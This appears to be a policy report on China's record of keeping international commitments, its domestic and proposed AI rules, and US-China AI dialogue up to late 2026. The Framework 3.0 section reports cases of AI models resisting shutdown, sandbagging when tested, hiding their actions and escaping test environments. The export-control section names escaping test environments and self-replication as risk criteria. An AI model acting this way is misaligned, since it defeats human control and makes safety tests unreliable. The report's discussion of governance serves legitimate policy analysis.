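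China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in September 1996, on the same day as the United States. Neither country has ratified it, and it is not in force. China's last acknowledged test was two months before it signed, and the last American one was in 1992. China probably gave up more by stopping, because it had carried out only 45 tests, compared with over 1,000 by the United States. A worldwide network of sensors would almost certainly detect a large explosion but might miss a very small one. In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret low-yield test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the sensors said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time.

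China's promises on missiles were vaguer at first, and it kept them less well. In 1992, as the United States lifted sanctions, China agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier countries that China has not joined. American officials then concluded that it had sent M-11 missiles or their parts to Pakistan. Because the M-11's range was close to the regime's threshold of 300 kilometres, the two governments could dispute whether the guidelines covered it. After new sanctions, China agreed in 1994 to a broader and clearer ban, based on a missile's actual capability rather than its maker's description. China made further promises in 2000 and published export controls in 2002. Sales of complete missiles became much rarer, but the United States has continued to penalise Chinese companies for supplying parts, including to Pakistan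 in 2023 and 2024.

Unlike these promises, the Chemical Weapons Convention has brought many foreign inspectors into China. Since 1997 China has declared former weapons facilities and admitted inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times. The US government still says it cannot certify that China complies fully, partly because of military-linked research on toxins. But the inspections show that Chinese leaders will accept foreign checks on an important commercial industry when other countries accept the same.

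### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The commitment was voluntary and left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. Most of the public evidence on compliance came from private security companies.

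FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks, by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, the monthly number of break-ins fell from over 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

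FireEye was more cautious about crediting the agreement, because the decline had begun more than a year earlier. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking units, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in 2015. John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's campaign, emphasised the indictments, according to MIT Technology Review.

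The monthly figures are still consistent with the promise having had some effect, because about half of the fall came after July 2015. Some of that was just before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye suspected that Chinese officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. They might equally have been starting to carry out the deal they were about to make. The threat of sanctions helped to produce the deal, so it makes little sense to treat the threat and the deal as rival explanations.

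Commercial theft may also have fallen less than the number of break-ins. Lawfare compared FireEye's chart with the company's own list of intrusions after the promise, whose targets included semiconductor makers, American technology companies and a healthcare organisation. In several of these cases FireEye did not see the hackers take anything. In others the hackers looked at navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. Because the promise banned only theft for commercial advantage, investigators could see a break-in without knowing whether it broke the promise. FireEye also saw only part of the activity, mostly on its customers' networks, and would have missed hackers who had become better at hiding.

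China's restraint seems to have lasted two or three years. In early 2018, American intelligence agencies still judged the volume of Chinese hacking to be well below its level before the agreement. By the end of that year, with a trade war under way, US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors charged two men linked to its Ministry of State Security with large-scale hacking of technology companies.

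### The South China Sea award

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. Members accept that a tribunal can settle many of their disputes, although China had excluded some subjects, including sea boundaries, before the Philippines brought a case in 2013. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef.

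China took no part in the case. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and called the award "null and void". Under the convention, the tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction and its award is binding even on a party that stays away, so China breached a legal obligation.

Satellite images showed that China then kept its bases in the area and armed them, although Xi had said in 2015 that it had no intention of militarising the islands. China let Filipino fishermen return to one disputed reef, Scarborough Shoal, in late 2016, after a new Philippine president had set the award aside and sought better relations. The concession depended on that relationship, and by 2023 Chinese coastguard ships were firing water cannon at Philippine vessels.

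### The Phase One purchases

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. The Jakarta Post (2022) reports a calculation by Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics that China bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of that total. This was less than it would have bought if it had kept buying at 2017 levels.

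The promise was unusually precise, and easy to check because customs figures come out every month. But missing the target does not prove bad faith if the target was never realistic. Bown notes in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, republished by WITA, that eighteen months of rising tariffs had already lost American exporters many of their Chinese customers. The pandemic then came weeks after the signing. The deal also required over 60% more in additional purchases in 2021 than in 2020, so China could not catch up after a slow start.

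China conceded less on the issues that mattered more to it. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), some experts judged that Chinese negotiators had postponed most questions about subsidies, forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft to future talks.

The Phase One deal had no tribunal, but the US government could have responded to the shortfall with new tariffs. It did not do so at the time, and it did not open a formal investigation into whether China had kept its side of the deal until October 2025 (USTR, 2025).

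### The American record by the same tests

Leaving a treaty under its exit clause is not a breach, but the other parties still lose the benefits they negotiated. When the United States has left agreements, it has mostly done so this way.

| Agreement or ruling | What the United States did | Withdrawal or breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Left in 2002 after six months' notice | Lawful withdrawal |
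| INF Treaty | Left in 2019 after six months' notice, having accused Russia of cheating | Lawful withdrawal |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 | Lawful withdrawal |
| Iran nuclear deal | Reimposed sanctions in 2018 while inspectors were reporting that Iran kept the limits | Abandoned a political commitment; lawyers dispute whether it also breached a UN resolution |
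| International Court of Justice ruling for Nicaragua, 1986 | Rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN resolution calling for compliance | Breach |
| WTO panel on tariffs against China, 2020 | Kept the tariffs and appealed to a body that could no longer hear the case | Found inconsistent with WTO rules, but the finding never became final |

The Nicaragua case is the closest American parallel to the South China Sea award. The court found that the United States had unlawfully mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported rebels. The US government had already withdrawn from the proceedings, denying that the court had jurisdiction, much as China did thirty years later.

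On trade, the United States has changed many policies after losing at the WTO but has resisted some rulings for years. It kept using "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, despite repeated rulings against it. In USTR's *WTO Report on US Action Against China Shows Necessity for Reform* (2020), released after a panel ruled on American tariffs against China, the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, called the WTO "completely inadequate" to stop harmful Chinese practices. The appeals body could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges. China has also taken advantage of the lack of judges, by appealing after a panel upheld American duties on solar panels.

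China and the United States now publish yearly reports criticizing each other's compliance with WTO rules, and neither government is a neutral judge. China's commerce ministry has published its reports since 2023 and accuses the United States of "trade bullying" (MOFCOM, 2025). The latest American equivalent is USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026).

The United States also missed its final deadline for destroying chemical weapons, in 2012, and finished in 2023. It reported the delay and inspectors watched the work, so other treaty members had little reason to suspect that it was keeping the weapons. China has no comparable list of withdrawals, but it has accepted far fewer limits on its armed forces. For example, it has never agreed to a ceiling on its nuclear weapons, so it has had no such treaty to leave.

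In talks on an AI agreement, Chinese negotiators could point out that an American president can drop an agreement that the other side is keeping, as happened with Iran. American negotiators could reply that it can be very hard for outsiders to tell what Chinese officials have told companies to do.

### What predicts compliance?

The table sets out the Chinese cases. The ratings are rough judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

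| Rule | Could others see a breach? | How precise was it? | Conflict with core security interests | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings | Usually, if the policy was published | High | Low | Mostly complied, often late and narrowly |
| CFC-11 ban | Yes, after several years | High | Low | Failed to stop illegal production, then acted |
| Ban on nuclear tests | Yes, for large tests | High | High | No confirmed test since 1996 |
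| Missile export promises | Partly | Low, then higher | Moderate | Continued some exports, later restricted them |
| Commercial hacking | Partly | Low, because it depended on purpose | Moderate | Reduced hacking for a few years |
| South China Sea award | Yes | High | High | Rejected the ruling |
| Phase One purchases | Yes | High | Low | Bought 57% of the agreed total |

China has broken commitments even when the violations were easy to see. Other countries could see it arming the disputed islands, and public statistics showed that its purchases fell short of what it had promised. Precise terms did not guarantee compliance either, but the missile case suggests that they help, because China had less room for argument once its promise covered what a missile could do.

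Several improvements followed outside pressure. China made clearer missile promises after American sanctions, and agreed to the hacking deal after a threat of sanctions. Publicity seems to have been enough in the CFC-11 case, where the government had little to gain from protecting a few illegal factories. Pressure failed in the South China Sea, where Chinese leaders cared much more about the outcome and the Philippines was too weak to impose serious consequences.

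Core security interests would predict China's refusal of the South China Sea award, but not its restraint under the test ban. China held back from large tests even though its military had more to learn from them than the American military did. One likely reason is that the other nuclear powers were holding back too, and a Chinese test would have given them an excuse to resume. The South China Sea award would have required China to give up its claims without any similar restraint from others in return.

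China has tended to comply when others could detect a breach, when complying did not require giving up too much, and when another state could reward or punish it. The same is largely true of the United States, which accepted many WTO rulings on individual products but left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it decided that it wanted missile defences more than the treaty's limits.

### How much can these cases say about AI?

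Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four or five factors that often occur together. They also give a very imprecise estimate of how often China keeps its promises. Even if one generously counted five as kept and treated the seven as a random sample of China's promises, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 29% to 96%.

These cases are not a random sample. Including the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong, which the British government says China is breaking, would make the record worse, while including the chemical weapons inspections would improve it. The WTO count covers only policies that other members noticed and thought they could challenge. China was also much weaker when it made many of these promises, and it badly wanted access to foreign markets and technology, so it may be less willing to give way now.

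These cases are more useful for comparing possible AI rules than for deciding whether China is trustworthy. A duty to test commercial models before release would resemble the trade and ozone rules. Compliance would cost fairly little, and the main risk would be companies or local officials ignoring the rule. A limit on training the most capable models would be closer to arms control. Chinese and American leaders might both see it as a threat to national security, and a breach would be harder to detect than a large nuclear test. But both countries would give something up, as they did when they stopped nuclear testing, so China's rejection of the South China Sea award is a poor guide to how it would treat such a limit.

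The earlier record is least reassuring on speed. WTO members typically waited three years or more for China to change a policy, and scientists took about as long to notice the extra CFC-11 and trace much of it to eastern China. Trade and the ozone layer could withstand those delays, but a hidden training run on 10,000 chips, as in the earlier example, would finish in 290 days.

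## What does China say about AI rules, and what does it enforce at home?

Chinese leaders call for international AI rules more often than American leaders do, but their main proposals set no limit on how capable a country's models may become. At home, the government strictly enforces rules on the content public chatbots may produce. Its warnings about losing control of AI appear mostly in guidance that companies can ignore without penalty.

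### What China proposes abroad

China's foreign ministry set out the country's basic position in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI and wanted developing countries to have a larger say. It also objected to governments using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It named no country, but the United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips that same week.

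The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's government published at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, deals mostly with development, including computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. On safety, it proposes testing AI systems for risks, treating riskier systems more strictly and sharing information about threats.

Xi Jinping attended the same annual conference for the first time in July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of Chinese statements, quotes him as saying that "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. Western safety researchers share these goals, but the goals don't commit China to any particular test or limit.

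China has practical reasons to prefer rules made at the United Nations. It has a veto in the Security Council, and it can often count on developing countries' support in the General Assembly. It would have much less influence over rules that the United States wrote with its allies. There is also a reasonable argument for using the UN, since an AI accident could harm countries that have no AI industry. But more than 190 governments would have to agree on inspections that mainly concern the United States and China.

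Chinese officials and companies treat access to chips as part of the debate over AI rules. The main grievance at the 2026 World AI Conference was American export controls and blacklists, not tariffs, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). If a safety agreement left those controls in place, Chinese leaders might see it as a commitment to remain behind the United States in AI.

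China's own institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states have joined as founding members. It is based in Shanghai and aims to close the "intelligence gap" that developing countries face, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, calls China's record with technology governance bodies patchy and points to several Chinese-led platforms that came to nothing. Such an organisation could still train officials and spread common standards, even without the power to inspect laboratories.

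In September 2026, when Amodei and other American industry figures called for slower development, Chinese officials agreed about the danger but did not offer to slow down. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He added that no country or company could find the answer alone, and that the UN should play the main role. Amodei's plan also called for restricting chip sales to China, so Beijing's hostility to the plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits.

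### Which rules bind Chinese developers

China has no general AI law. Its binding AI rules mostly cover services that companies offer to the public. The most important are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model before they list it, so registration works much like a licence. The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

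The tests follow a standard that lists 31 risks, issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee. Eight concern content such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and false information. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial misconduct or the rights of individuals. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The last requirement prevents a developer from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

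The standard also requires reviewers to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, although the rule against terrorist content might cover some dangerous answers.

The measures do not apply to research, or to models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore build a very capable model and use it internally without registering it. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention have similar gaps.

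The government has compromised even on political content to protect the industry. Officials first drafted a rule that all training data must comply with the state's information controls, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. They then adopted a milder version. Censorship matters a great deal to the Communist Party, so if officials relaxed a rule on it, developers could expect some success in lobbying against a costly safety test.

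Since 2023 the regulator has added narrower rules. Companies must label AI-generated content, and a regulation on companion chatbots bans AI partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. Legislators also added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new duties for companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) says the regulator has become cautious about new binding law and prefers to keep its influence through yearly guidance.

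The registration system could still be useful for an international agreement. China already has officials who examine models before release and can demand information about training data and algorithms. The government could add a test for dangerous capabilities to that process without creating a new agency. But foreign governments do not see the results, so they would need other evidence that the officials had run the test and acted on any failures.

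### What Framework 3.0 says about loss of control

Chinese officials discuss loss of control at much greater length in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the committee that wrote the registration standard, prepared the framework under the internet regulator's guidance. The regulator released it on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

In the preface, TC260 says AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. It then cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or hid what they had done. Other models in these reports broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question both human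 control and the reliability of safety tests.

The framework also has an appendix on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), the appendix advises companies to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when it is no longer in use.

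TC260 warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them. The previous version warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. It proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread, a response that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

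This series has covered biological risk since its first version in 2024, in which TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain biological weapons. China's AI regulator raised the combination of AI and biology again in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China. These warnings have little legal force compared with the registration standard. China has no public rule that requires developers to measure, before releasing a model, how much it would help someone make a pathogen.

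| Chinese rule | Binding on developers? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Content, training data, registration |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Marks on AI-generated content |
| Regulation on companion chatbots (2026) | Yes | Minors and emotional dependence |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but it adds no new duties | General support for AI development and safety |
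| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Nearly all risks, including loss of control |

Guidance like this can become binding in stages. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for each industry, and companies apply those rules. The registration test shows that a standard can become binding in practice once a regulator relies on it. If a future version of that test covered deception or resistance to shutdown, the warnings in Framework 3.0 would start to affect which models Chinese companies could release.

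There are also reasons to doubt this will happen soon. TC260 calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), though it also promises to give safety equal weight. According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

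TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese negotiators might therefore raise American export controls in talks that the United States meant to be only about safety. They might do so in good faith, since a sudden loss of chips or software updates could make some systems less secure. But it would make a narrow agreement harder to reach.

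### China's own AI export controls

In October 2026, a month after TC260 criticised foreign export controls, China proposed its own for AI. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of any listed technology with the commerce ministry in advance. The bans and licensing requirements were still proposals in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

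The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of uses.

No released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and the largest training runs used only about a fifth of that amount. Four models were already above the parameter limit, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers often build models that have many parameters but use only a small part of them for each answer, which saves compute. A developer could avoid this condition by keeping a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

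The ranking condition is the vaguest, because the ministries have not said which ranking they will use. It is also hard to explain on safety grounds, since a popular model is not necessarily dangerous. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property, though it notes that Xi regards such protection as part of national security. The draft also covers methods for making very thin solar wafers, which suggests a commercial motive too.

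Other parts of the draft fit the ministry's safety argument better. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at producing malicious code and evading defences. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* also lists escaping from test environments and self-replication among the criteria. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology to threaten "the shared security of humanity".

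If the ban becomes law, it will be one of China's few binding rules on a dangerous capability. But it will govern only exports, so a Chinese company could still build such a system, and the Chinese armed forces could still use it.

### What the controls mean for open-weight models

China's leading developers publish many of their best models and have good reasons to continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists investment, talent and goodwill abroad among them. Publishing also lets other people run a model on their own chips when the developer has too few to serve them.

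The draft would not stop this practice. Models that are already public are exempt, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministry has promised "automatic" licences for new open-source releases above the thresholds, which would allow an export once the company had registered it. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence, but a company would need one to install a restricted model on servers abroad.

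Nobody yet knows how automatic these licences would be. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for granting such licences for technology, and that they usually take ten working days for imported goods. He expects the government to monitor open releases more than obstruct them. But officials would gain the power to delay or block a particular model, and developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

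The main advantage for an international agreement is that Chinese officials would know about a powerful open-weight model before anyone could download it, and could ask for a safety test then. The draft does not require a test, so a company could get a licence for a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

The draft also weakens China's objection in principle to export controls, because the Chinese and American governments now both claim the right to decide which AI technology may leave their countries. Chinese officials could reply that their version leaves foreigners free to use Chinese AI, while the American controls are meant to slow a rival down.

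### The case for pressure before agreement

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese leaders will not negotiate in good faith under present conditions. He was writing before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He accepts that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, but thinks it mainly wants one to get American technology. At the only formal talks, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

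McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind in AI. He says China believes it can catch up, so it worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a tool that strong powers use to protect their advantages. China has also never been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, he says, which pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards their first arms control agreements.

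He proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, and keeping them out of any safety talks. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides. It would also expect the United States, with its better models, to detect and punish a breach.

His argument has a weakness, because he calls any agreement impossible to verify today but relies on detection later. A lead in AI might help analysts search satellite images or intercepted messages, but it would not get inspectors into a Chinese data centre. A larger lead could also make Chinese leaders less willing to sign, because an agreement might make their disadvantage permanent. Lawfare published another objection, that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state and so more likely to follow its priorities.

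McGuire's view of Chinese intentions would look wrong if China accepted a burdensome limit and checks on its compliance while the gap was still small and Washington had added no new pressure. His view would look stronger if Chinese officials used another round of safety talks mainly to ask for chips. Some outcomes would be inconclusive. For example, he could attribute a Chinese concession to existing controls.

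His remedy could fail even if he is right about China's motives. If the American lead reached two years and China still refused to negotiate, Washington would have spent two years learning that pressure didn't work, while AI kept improving in both countries.

### Statements as evidence of willingness

MIRI reads the Chinese record more hopefully. It cites China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and several prominent scientists who fear AI could cause human extinction. According to AI Safety in China, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in 2025 that China would not take part in "reckless" competition, and compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating.

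These statements show that the subject is acceptable at the top of the Chinese government, which makes negotiation easier. They are weaker evidence that China would accept limits, because the speakers give up almost nothing by making them. MIRI also selects statements that support its own campaign for an international agreement. For example, it quotes TC260's warning about self-improving AI but not the passage that makes development the first priority.

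The United States could test MIRI's reading by offering China equal, verifiable limits. If China refused without proposing an alternative, that reading would be much less convincing. The US government has made no such public offer, so China has been able to praise cooperation without deciding what it would give up. Chinese leaders could provide better evidence on their own, for example by extending registration to models that laboratories use internally or inviting foreign experts to watch a safety test.

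### What Chinese experts want, and why they distrust Washington

Chinese foreign policy experts were cautiously optimistic after the Chinese and US presidents agreed in May 2026 to set up an AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on shared dangers, such as comparing test methods and rehearsing for accidents. She fears that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants detailed rules to support the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, though he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

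Cai Cuihong of Fudan University states the main condition most clearly, saying that China would exchange incident reports and test methods with the United States but would not accept reviews or compliance rules that Washington had defined alone. She also warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and the movement of researchers.

Chinese officials can find support for this distrust in American policy debates. McGuire recommends talks combined with "maximum pressure", and Amodei's plan would keep the limits on China's chips. A Chinese official who read both could reasonably suspect that an American safety proposal was a way to keep China behind. Many American officials, in turn, suspect that China wants a safety dialogue to get the chip controls lifted.

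The experts' optimism is limited evidence, because they influence the debate in China but do not make policy, and academics there have little freedom to accuse their own government of bad faith. Their conditions are more informative, because negotiators could try them out. Experts from both countries could design a few tests together and run them separately on their own models. If Chinese officials refused even that, a lack of reciprocity would no longer convincingly explain the refusal. If American officials insisted on writing the tests alone, Cai's doubts would seem justified.

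### Do Chinese laboratories care about safety beyond the rules?

Chinese laboratories may also do little more on safety than the regulator requires. Two findings give this view some support. The Future of Life Institute's index attributed the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to regulation, and when the same state-affiliated think tank tested coding models, most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks.

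More recent reports suggest that some developers do more. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had created a new safety department, and that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber attacks. These steps might be voluntary, or the companies might be responding to private instructions or anticipating new rules. The evidence that developers act voluntarily would be stronger if one delayed a profitable release because of a danger that no Chinese regulator tests for, and published its reasons.

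If the compliance view is right, an agreement would depend more on Chinese officials than on the convictions of Chinese engineers. Laboratories that carefully follow the registration test would probably also follow a test for biological or cyber risks if they had to pass it to release a model. But they would tend to ignore any danger the government had not listed.

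## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither government has put that in writing. None of these commitments is legally binding or limits how capable either country's models may become.

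### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Biden administration had to push for the first talks. Julian Gewirtz, then the senior China official at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first showed no interest, partly because it resented American export controls, but later decided that it had little to lose.

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. McGuire remembers the United States sending technical experts and China sending diplomats, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic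 Complexities* describes generalists on both sides.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts, so neither can easily deny it. But the statement doesn't define control, and a president with five minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still formally make the decision. The statement was also easy to agree to, since neither country was known to be planning to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons.

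The talks lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of officials with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Gewirtz's simpler explanation is that senior members of the new administration mocked AI safety and did not want talks. American interest returned in spring 2026, before either country had created the missing institutions, which supports his explanation.

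### Beijing, May 2026

The immediate cause of the change was Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. According to Gewirtz, it convinced American officials that dangerous capabilities already existed. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would deny China such models while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

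After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda or date. A week later, the US government had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

AI Safety in China reports that Bessent said publicly he expected the dialogue to aim at keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" and to begin within four to eight weeks. It began after about four months.

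### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the 21st that they were also discussing AI. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the teams agreed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would set up the dialogue, and the two men then held its first session.

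Xi was in Washington that week, and each government published its own version of the results. The table uses the wording from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
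| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This disagreement is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about reports of oral agreements between the presidents.

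Neither text defines "incident." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

The American agenda had grown since May. Bessent now mentioned AI agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But before the summit, Trump had written that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). That position is compatible with talks about risks but not with talks about limits.

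### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed. His remarks, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length, contain three different rules:

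- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The broadest version would require a person to take part even in a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, while the narrowest would allow a general to order an offensive and let machines choose every target.

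The Chinese account contains none of these rules. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That phrase could refer equally to weapons or to a company's chatbot. Xi's statement is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House had not responded to a request for more detail when Frudd (2026) published *Bessent*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi may well have agreed to it in private, but a Chinese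 commander who ignored it would not be breaking any promise China has published.

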